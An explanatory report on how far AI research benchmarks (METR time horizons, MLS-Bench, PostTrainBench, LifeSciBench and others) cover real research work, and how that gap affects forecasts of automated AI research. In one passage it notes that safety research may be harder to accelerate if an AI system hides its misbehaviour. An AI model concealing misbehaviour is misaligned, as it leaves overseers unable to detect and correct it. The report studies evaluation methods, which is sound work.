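# How much of research AI evaluations cover, and what the gap does to forecasts

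## What research involves, and how AI is tested on it

AI evaluation means giving AI systems tasks and scoring what they produce. Most tests of how well AI can do research set a fixed goal and have results that are easy to check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests or a small model reaches a lower error rate. Research includes plenty of work like that, but also work that is harder to check, such as choosing a question, judging whether the evidence supports a conclusion, or deciding that an approach has failed. People now use scores on the easily checked work to predict when AI will do research by itself, especially AI research, so it matters how much of the job those scores leave out.

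### One project from start to finish

One project in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) serves as an example. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three co-authors set out to build a warning system for tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data such as patient records. The system was meant to detect distribution shift, where new data differ from the data the models relied on, as when a hospital starts to see a different kind of patient. The models' predictions become unreliable when this happens. The stages below are common to most such projects, but the details are illustrative.

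A research project begins with a choice of what to study and how. For example, a group might decide that detecting distribution shift is worth several months, and that looking for warning signs inside the model is more promising than comparing the new data with the old. Nobody can grade that decision when it is made. Supervisors and colleagues have opinions, often good ones, but the results come months or years later, and they never show how the projects the group turned down would have gone.

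The group then reads earlier work, because someone may have built such a detector already. An expert can point to a paper that the group missed, but no one has a list of everything a good survey should contain, and experts may disagree about whether a survey is complete. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, raises the same problem for AI research assistants.

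Much of a study's quality depends on its design, which includes the datasets, the rival methods for comparison, the number of repetitions, and what result would count against the idea. The group could easily create artificial shifts by altering a dataset, but these may look nothing like the shifts that happen in a hospital. An experienced colleague can see this weakness but a program can't, because a badly designed experiment can run without errors just as a good one does.

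*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts coding as part of experimental design. We treat it separately here because code is much easier to check than the rest of the design. The code runs or crashes, its tests pass or fail, and if the group rebuilds a rival method from a published paper, the result should be close to the published number. These checks still miss some errors. If test data leak into the training data, for example, the code runs and the results look misleadingly good. Running the experiments is also easy to check in some ways, since a crashed machine shows up in the logs. For very large training runs, however, Chan and colleagues describe monitoring as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

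If the first five detectors fail, the group can use a statistics package to check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Researchers could still disagree about whether the five failures mean that no such detector can work, or only that these five were poorly chosen. They could also disagree about whether to stop, a decision that can come at any stage. Researchers go back from results to design, and sometimes to the question itself, and knowing how far back to go is a good part of the skill.

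Finally, the group writes a paper and referees judge it, but their judgments are noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results: half of the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The last two figures are consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. If both accept only 12 or 13 of the same papers, they disagree on about 25. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments rather than verify every line.

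The inexpensive, reliable checks are therefore those on code, in the middle of a project, and most benchmarks also test this stage. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mainly concern software engineering rather than, for example, generating research ideas and deciding which to pursue.

### How evaluators build a test

A model, here, is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so developers wrap it in software that shows it the state of a computer, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the loop. This software is called the scaffold, or harness, and the model and scaffold together are called an agent. An agent's score always depends on both. In separate work on long coding jobs, engineers at Anthropic found that the scaffold's design substantially affected performance. But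 a scaffold cannot make up for a weak model. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, that GPT-2, a model from 2019, fails in the loop that METR uses for newer models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Each task has instructions, a working environment and a grader. For example, in SWE-bench Verified the agent gets a bug report from a real software project, and the grader runs the project's tests. The repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators run each task several times and combine the results. Over the following months or years, developers improve their models until scores approach the maximum. The benchmark is then saturated, and evaluators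 can learn little from it about further progress.

A task is checkable when a program or an answer key can score the result reliably and cheaply. Otherwise, evaluators can have another model grade the work against a written rubric, which is flexible but needs calibration against human judgment, or they can pay experts, who are slow and expensive. Anthropic's rule is that a task is good enough to include if two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Most of the coding in the Toronto project would meet that standard, but the choice of question would not.

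How easily a task can be checked affects training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. METR (2026) explained in a January note that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to make gradable tasks that do not overstate performance on real work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that there may not have been the same speed-up in work that is harder to check.

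A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually a human baseline, which is the measured time and success of skilled people on the same task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. For example, if two attempts took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean would be √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. These professionals have not worked on the project before, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and probably less for somebody who already knows the project.

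METR researchers, among them Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), used such baselines to derive the time horizon, which is the length of task, given as the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how much human labour a successful run replaces, not how long an agent can work unattended, and the agent usually needs far less time than the person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly in public models and getting harder to measure.

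### Long, hard and open-ended

A time horizon measures the length of tasks. Longer tasks are not necessarily harder or closer to research, and harder tasks are not necessarily closer to research either.

A task is long if it takes a skilled person many hours of connected work. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. Moving a large old program to a new version of its programming language is a long task. It can take weeks because each repair exposes the next fault, but every step is routine and the job is over when the program runs.

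A hard task is one that few people can do. A problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad states exactly what to prove and takes a strong contestant an hour or two, but nearly everyone would fail to solve it. Human working time is a poor measure of this kind of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a few minutes for someone who knows how, but many more people know how to multiply. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise because models already answer questions that require years of study, yet still struggle with ordinary tasks.

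The time a task takes humans also doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

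In open-ended work, the researcher must also decide on the question, the method, or what would count as success. Such work can be quick and easy. A graduate student can suggest a sensible follow-up to a finished experiment in ten minutes, but there is no answer key to check the suggestion against. Rein told AXRP that much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what to do, whereas METR's tasks come with instructions. One of his colleagues would not call any of those tasks messy, partly because of the instructions.

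Some open-ended research can still be checked automatically. A mathematician may try any method to find a proof, and a proof-checking program can determine whether the proof is correct. Automatic checking fails when the researcher also has to work out what counts as success.

In one task from METR's collection, an agent has to repair the scrambled embeddings of a neural network (the lists of numbers that represent its inputs). Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do decently, and they need some feel for how such networks behave. The task is a good test of research engineering, but because the agent is given the goal, success shows very little about whether it would have picked a problem worth eight hours of work.

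### Why the gap matters

Forecasts of very fast AI progress generally assume that AI systems will do AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. These forecasts draw directly on benchmarks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Companies also use the automation of AI research as a threshold in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Evaluators have begun to study from inside a company how much AI speeds up AI research, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

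Another reason is that AI may speed up some kinds of research more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. If so, automation that works best on measurable tasks would help developers make models more capable before it helped them make models safe.

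Benchmark success can overstate research ability because the tests lean towards work that is easy to check, developers train on similar work, and real projects are messier. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested to Rein that if a process needs five skills, an AI with four of them is in a very different position from an AI with all five. Rein thought the concern was legitimate. He gave a partial answer, that performance on a varied enough set of tasks should correlate with skills outside it. He said that testing this would require held-out tasks that differ from the rest in some systematic way, and that METR had not done this at the time. Until someone does, a forecaster who infers research ability directly from a benchmark will tend to expect automated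 research too early.

AI systems may have research abilities that no benchmark tests. Almost no benchmarks cover the choice of research ideas, but this shows only that such benchmarks are hard to build. The limited evidence available does not suggest that AI systems lack this ability. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. A company that assumed its models could not do any untested work could put safeguards in place too late. Even consistent failure on a test is weak evidence of inability. When a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic advises checking the task and its grader, since the usual cause is a broken task.

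## Listing research tasks and marking which ones tests cover

An evaluator can put a number on the gap between tests and research by dividing the research into tasks, giving each task a weight, recording which evaluations test it and how fully, and adding up. The formula is

C = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where C is the coverage, wᵢ is the weight of task i, and cᵢ is how fully existing evaluations test that task. The weights sum to 1. Each cᵢ runs from 0, when no evaluation tests the task, to 1, when evaluations test everything that matters in it.

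The mark cᵢ describes the tests, not the AI. If somebody built a thorough test of experimental design and every model failed it, the mark for design would still be 1. Coverage and scores are easy to confuse because people quote both as percentages.

The table below shows the six stages of an illustrative project, weighted first by working time and then by their influence on the result.

| Stage | Coverage cᵢ | Weight by time | Product | Weight by influence | Product |
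|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Choosing the question | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Design | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Implementation | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Interpretation | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Writing | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The same tests cover 54% of the project when tasks are weighted by working time and 25% when they are weighted by influence. Implementation accounts for two thirds of the 54%, because it takes 40% of the working time and has good tests. The figure is lower by influence because choosing the question has the most influence and no test covers it.

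### Dividing the work and marking it

Published lists of research tasks differ a good deal. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four activities, from coming up with ideas to analysing results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six stages, and *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses eight, including replying to referees and making posters, slides and videos. If an evaluator weighted those eight stages equally, publicity would count as much as all the coding and experiments. None of the three lists has a separate entry for deciding when to abandon an approach. An evaluator who thinks this decision matters has to add it, because a task missing from the list effectively gets zero weight.

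Broad stages are hard to mark directly, so it helps to split them into tasks. Design in the Toronto project included choosing the datasets, the rival methods, the number of repetitions and the result that would count against the idea. Suppose these four tasks matter equally, and test coverage is marked 0.8 for choosing the rival methods and 0 for the other three. The mark for design is then 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2.

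Marks from different benchmarks can't simply be added, because the benchmarks may overlap. If one covers 0.5 of implementation and another covers 0.6, together they cover between 0.6 and all of it. Most coding benchmarks test similar skills, so the true figure is probably closer to 0.6.

Tests of separate stages also miss what goes wrong between them. Kong and colleagues give several examples, such as an idea that looks promising until someone implements it, or a paper that describes results more strongly than the data allow. They found no benchmark that followed the whole process from idea to publication as rigorously as people would. An evaluator can deal with this by listing the handovers between stages as separate tasks, most of which would get low marks for coverage.

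### Choosing the weights and testing their effect

The right weights depend on what the total is for. Weighting tasks by working time suits an estimate of how many hours of labour AI could take over. Weighting them by influence is better for judging whether AI could produce good research by itself, because even a flawless implementation has little value if the research question was pointless.

Time is the easier of the two to measure. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies use automatic time-tracking software to record how their researchers spend their days, and survey staff about how much AI helps with each kind of task. They propose this to track the progress of automation, but the records would also provide weights for the tasks. The main obstacles they see are building the software and protecting researchers' privacy.

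Time weights shift as AI takes over work. Suppose the illustrative project took 100 hours, 40 of them on implementation, and AI cuts those 40 hours to 10. The project now takes 70 hours. The covered part falls from 54 hours to 27, so coverage falls from 54% to 27 ÷ 70 = 39%, even though the tests are the same. Comparisons of coverage across years should therefore hold the weights fixed at a stated date, or at least report the change in weights separately.

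No log records influence, so someone has to judge it. One way is to ask experienced researchers how much worse a finished project would be if a mediocre colleague had handled one stage and excellent ones had handled the rest. They should answer separately and before they see the coverage marks, because someone who knows that "choosing the question" is marked zero can change the total a lot by adjusting that task's weight. Benchmark builders are a poor choice for the same reason. Researchers will disagree, and the range of totals from their individual weights is more informative than a single total from the averaged weights.

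A disagreement about how to divide weight between two tasks affects coverage only if the tasks have different marks. Moving an amount of weight δ from task j to task i changes coverage by δ(cᵢ − cⱼ). In the example, moving 0.10 from implementation to choosing the question lowers coverage by 0.10 × 0.9, or 9 points, from 54% to 45%. Moving any amount from design to interpretation changes nothing, since both have a mark of 0.2. Changing a task's mark changes coverage in proportion to that task's weight. If a new benchmark raised the mark for choosing the question from 0 to 0.5, coverage would rise by 5 points with the time weights and by 15 points with the influence weights.

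### Benchmarks of AI research

The table below places seven well-known benchmarks of AI research on the map of research tasks. The descriptions of tasks and scoring come from Kirgis and colleagues, Fei and colleagues, and the PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench teams. The last column is a judgment based on those descriptions.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What scores the result | Stages it mainly tests |
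|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published computational studies from their code and data | A program that compares outputs | Implementation |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site | The competition's metric, set against the human leaderboard | Implementation |
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems in machine learning | A program, with human experts as comparison | Implementation, some design |
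| PaperBench | Replicate 20 AI papers | A detailed rubric for each paper | Implementation |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small language model to do well on a given test | The trained model's score on that test | Implementation, some design |
| MLS-Bench | Improve one component of a machine-learning system, in 140 tasks | A program, with published human methods as comparison | Design and implementation |
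| MLR-Bench | Take topics from 201 workshops' worth of material through to a paper | A language model with a review rubric | All stages, with weaker scoring |

CORE-Bench and PaperBench start from finished studies, so other people have already chosen the question and the method. Fei and colleagues classify both, along with MLE-Bench, as tests of execution only.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a raw language model, one of seven target tests, internet access and ten hours on a single powerful graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. The agent has to find or make the data, choose a training method, and decide what to do when a run takes too long. These are real design decisions, but the target test defines success in advance.

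*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers more of design. To reward new methods instead of better tuning, it lets the agent edit only the component under study and freezes the rest. It also limits the size of the submitted model where size could help. Each task includes at least three strong human methods and at least three settings where the new method must work. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, so strong results in one setting cannot make up for a bad failure in another. Agents did better at tuning than at inventing methods, and had trouble forming hypotheses and using a limited number of trials well. Each task supplies the research question, so agents did not have to find one.

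Lyu and colleagues also compared their benchmark with 19 others. They classified 11 as not asking for a new method, five as partly asking for one, and three as fully asking for one. They had an interest in finding a gap for their own benchmark to fill, and another team might classify a few benchmarks differently, but it would take many such changes to alter the overall pattern.

MLR-Bench is the hardest to mark. It includes generating ideas and writing complete papers, so it nominally covers nearly everything, but a language model does the grading. Kong and colleagues report that such graders can favour long answers, positive verdicts and their own output. The example therefore takes a strict view and gives choosing the question a zero. A more lenient evaluator might give 0.3, which would raise coverage from 54% to 57% by time and from 25% to 34% by influence. Calculating both versions shows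 how much of the total depends on trusting a model's judgment.

PostTrainBench also shows that a test with a small weight can account for a large share of an overall gain. Rank and colleagues weight each of the seven target tests by the inverse of the gap between the raw models' score and that of the official versions, which the developers trained themselves. The gap is widest on function calling, in which a model has to write a correct instruction to a software tool. Raw models score 1.5% on it and official versions 85%, so it gets the smallest weight, about 7%. It still accounts for more than a third of the best agent's overall gain, because that agent raised the function-calling score to 75.9% and improved much less on the other tests.

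Equal weights would raise the best agent's average from 23.2% to 28.4% and the official models' average from 51.1% to 60.3%. The agent stays a little under half the official level with either weighting. Scores have since risen, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists 32.9% for Meta-Train, a system built for this kind of training, compared with the same 51.1% for the official models.

### Biology and laboratory work

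Evaluations cover less of the research in fields outside computing. Kong and colleagues note that most benchmarks of research concern machine learning and language processing, while fields such as chemistry and medicine have their own standards of evidence and ways of working. Coverage figures for AI research therefore can't be applied to science in general.

The broadest test in biology is probably LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026. According to *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), the company first surveyed practising life scientists about their most frequent work and sorted the answers into seven categories: handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation towards clinical use, and communication. This is a good way to start a task list because it begins with the work scientists do rather than with whatever is easy to test. Then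 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks, with rubrics that average 25 criteria each.

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, includes an example task that gives the model gene-activity data from a slide of cervical cancer. The model has to group the measured spots, identify the cell types and recommend one or two targeted therapies. The rubric awards points for, among other things, noticing that no group consists of immune cells and warning that this may limit one class of treatment. A response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of all tasks, 30.7% of design tasks and 30.3% of analysis tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 60.3% on LifeSciBench for that newer model, though this figure may come from a different version of the benchmark or a different measure than GPT-Rosalind's pass rates from June.

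LifeSciBench has tasks in every category on the scientists' list, but its marks should still be well below 1 because the model answers only once and can't ask questions, run experiments or revise its answer when results arrive. OpenAI itself notes that real research is iterative. The overall pass rate also implicitly weights each category by its number of tasks. Communication has only nine tasks, so it makes up 1.2% of the pass rate, which doesn't reflect how much time scientists spend writing.

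OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro covers analysis more narrowly and checks it more strictly. According to *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, the company controls how the data are produced, so it knows the right answer to each problem and a program can do the grading. However, every dataset was built to contain a findable answer, whereas working biologists often can't tell whether their data contain one.

Laboratory experiments are harder to test because a person or machine has to carry them out. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) partly avoids this difficulty by taking 52 problems from the records of real laboratories. It cuts off each record at a certain point and gives the tested agent only what the laboratory knew by then. The agent describes an experiment it wants in ordinary language. A separate agent looks up the result if the laboratory ran that experiment, or calculates one from the laboratory's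 data if it ran a similar one. Each request uses part of a budget, and some materials cannot be replaced once they run out. The tested agent then submits a report, which a judging model compares with what the laboratory later found.

This method tests design and interpretation together, and in some tasks the right answer is that the available budget can't settle the question. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100, while routes that experts drew from the records averaged 97.8. But the method depends on good records. The records include 78% of the decisive experiments on the expert routes, and an agent with an unusual idea is more likely to ask for something that nobody measured.

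TwinLab-Bench leaves out physical operation, but other evaluations come closer to testing it. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes 37 physics tasks in which agents control virtual instruments, because real ones are hard to reset and share and an agent could damage them. The benchmark in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) includes real experiments, as well as expert rubrics and checks that laboratory devices can carry out the protocol. A cautious evaluator would mark instrument handling as poorly covered and the handling of living material as even less covered.

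### Why tests gather on checkable tasks

Automatic scoring costs very little. In TwinLab-Bench, running the simulated laboratories and the judging model for all 52 tasks adds about $55 to the cost of testing an agent. Kirgis and colleagues instead asked researchers to grade answers to their own unpublished questions. This took days per paper, and the study could cover only two papers. Automatic scoring is also repeatable, so a benchmark's builders can test a new model on the day it comes out and compare it with last year's. But Kirgis and colleagues observe that automatic scoring limits the tasks to those whose success can be measured by a metric chosen beforehand.

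Even benchmarks with expert-written answers tend to favour questions whose answers are settled. OpenAI accepted a LifeSciBench task only if it had a verifiable answer or at least 90% of the reviewers in the field agreed. The rule is sensible because scores based on a disputed rubric would be meaningless, but it also excludes questions on which good scientists disagree, which are often the ones they research.

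Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to build checkable tasks, and the same task can end up in both training and testing. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained models to criticise an agent's ideas, using data from a set of environments that included some tasks from MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset of MLS-Bench. It then tested on all 30. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports that some of its training templates draw on MLS-Bench's sources. Both papers disclose the overlap, and neither case is unusual. The best-covered tasks on a coverage map are therefore also the ones that models are most likely to have been trained on. How far this training carries over to work that is harder to verify is an open question, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

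Human baselines push in the same direction because their cost grows with the length of the task. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, with two baselines per task. That requires

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 expert hours

or 80 working weeks of 40 hours. At an illustrative $300 an hour, the bill is $960,000, before anyone has paid for writing the tasks or running a model. Fifty one-hour tasks would need only 100 hours. The real figure for long tasks is likely to be higher, since some attempts fail. If half of them do, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, two successes per task require about 6,400 hours. Two successes are also a thin basis for estimating how long a task takes, because people's speeds vary so much.

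Open-ended projects are even harder to baseline. If each of the 50 tasks were a 1,000-hour research project, two baselines per task would take 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of one person's full-time work. The two researchers on each project would probably also take the question in different directions, so it isn't clear that their times would measure the same task.

Evaluators can avoid this expense where people have already done the work for other reasons. MLE-Bench uses results from past Kaggle contests, and MLS-Bench uses methods that researchers had already published. Chan and colleagues note that once a human baseline exists, comparing an AI system with people costs almost nothing extra. But relying on existing results limits tests to work that people have already scored in a comparable way. This excludes choosing research questions, for example, because no leaderboard measures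 how well people do it. Published results also leave out working times, so evaluators can tell whether an agent beat a human method but not how much labour it replaced.

Epoch AI points out that the most consequential AI research happens inside the largest companies, where outsiders can't easily see what it involves. It also notes that realistic experiments need more computing power than benchmark budgets usually allow. Running every MLS-Bench task takes about 705 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Rank and colleagues price an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the full run costs roughly $2,000. Researchers can judge some design decisions only through training runs that cost vastly more.

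Fei and colleagues argue that tests outside AI research, too, are concentrated where a reference answer is easy to compute, because a benchmark needs something to compare answers with. They say this determines, largely unnoticed, which science gets tested at all. Their own benchmark, AutoResearchEval, gives some support. Of its 100 tasks, 30 have a numerical target, and all 30 involve extending a method, correcting one or applying it under new conditions. The tasks about explaining a mechanism, reconciling conflicting findings or overturning a consensus are all among the other 70. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 30 tasks come from an earlier benchmark and partly reflect its builders' choices.

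For the other 70 tasks, Fei and colleagues set no numerical target and instead judged how soundly the agent had worked. This let them include questions that most benchmarks leave out. They started with 5,878 papers from nine fields but still removed those that relied purely on wet-lab experiments or on private data, because an agent in a software sandbox could not have done the work, however easy it was to judge the answers.

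## Reading a benchmark score within its limits

A benchmark score describes how one agent did on one set of tasks, as judged by one grader. Passing 60 tasks out of 100 is good evidence of how the agent would do on tasks of the same kind under the same conditions. But the percentage has no meaning outside that set, because the benchmark's builders could raise or lower it by adding easier or harder tasks. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing performance in human working time.

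### From success rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. For each agent they fit the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The method needs every attempt to count as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human performance.

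Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. An agent that succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks would therefore succeed on about 35% of 54-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and σ(x) = 0.8 when x = ln 4 = 1.386. Setting the bracket equal to this and solving for t gives

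t₈₀ = h ÷ 2^(1.386/β)

For an illustrative agent with h = 27 hours and β = 0.6, the divisor is 2^2.31, or about 5, and the 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizon depends heavily on β, as the table shows with h held at 27 hours.

| β | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47 | 35 minutes |
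| 0.4 | 11 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 hours |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 8.1 hours |

When METR applied the method to other benchmarks, it left out those where more than half of the AI models had a β below 0.25. At such low values, the time a task takes humans predicts a model's success too weakly for a time horizon to be informative.

Someone who needs very reliable work might want a 99% horizon. For the 27-hour agent, the formula gives about 8 minutes with β = 0.6 and about 30 minutes with β = 0.8. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

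The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit the top and bottom of an agent's results independently. METR explains that an agent that improves on tasks it seldom passes can end up with a lower 80% horizon, even though it hasn't become worse at anything. One statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An agent's results on tasks of about five hours are a better guide to its reliability at that length.

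An agent with a 50% success rate may consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found the same pattern when they reanalyzed METR's data. All attempts succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts at the same task were independent.

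A 50% benchmark score doesn't determine how much an agent would gain from a second try. If the agent has even odds on every task and its attempts are independent, a second try raises its success rate to 75%. If it instead always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has even odds on the rest, a second try raises the rate only to 58%, and no number of tries can raise it above 67%.

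### The trend up to November 2026

The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, and the longest took 30 hours. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The best horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

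Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this rate than in any single agent's horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI. If a task set happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every agent's horizon rises together and the trend hardly changes.

The trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The two calculations covered mostly the same models, and METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

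In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR still measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and it estimates that some of the new tasks would take far longer than the old ones. The update also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding.

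A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, since 2^(12/3.6) = 10.1. The original paper's doubling time of 207 days means growth of about 3.4-fold a year. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, which allows a rough check on the new figure. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The two horizons come from different task sets, so a closer match would be partly luck.

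A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project 27 hours. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with a project matters on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for a 27-hour task, which nobody has shown, a maintainer would need between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. An AI company estimating how much of its own engineers' time an agent could save should therefore not treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of their work.

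### Errors in the human times

The time horizon can't be more accurate than the human completion times it is based on, and these have several known faults. METR averages only successful attempts. In the original paper's two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so nearly half were excluded. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who were slow and gave up drop out of the average. Participants' unfamiliarity with the projects makes tasks look longer. Nobody knows whether these opposing errors are similar in size.

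Many of the human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimates for the other 26.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to include this uncertainty. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the November doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress.

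The trend survives because a constant error cancels out. Suppose every human time is too short by the same factor k. Every true horizon is then k × h, and

log₂(k × h) = log₂k + log₂h

Multiplying every task time by the same factor k moves each point on the graph up by log₂k and leaves the slope unchanged. The slope changes if the error grows with task length. For example, METR might have given the hardest tasks to its best people, making the recorded times for those tasks too short. Suppose the one-hour times are right but the 27-hour tasks would take a typical professional 54 hours. Horizons would then have risen from 1 hour to 54 hours, which is 5.75 doublings in 20 months instead of 4.75, and the doubling time would be 3.5 months instead of 4.2. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

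Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced log₂t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂t), which never falls but can rise faster in some places than in others. The curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the range where difficulty hardly rises.

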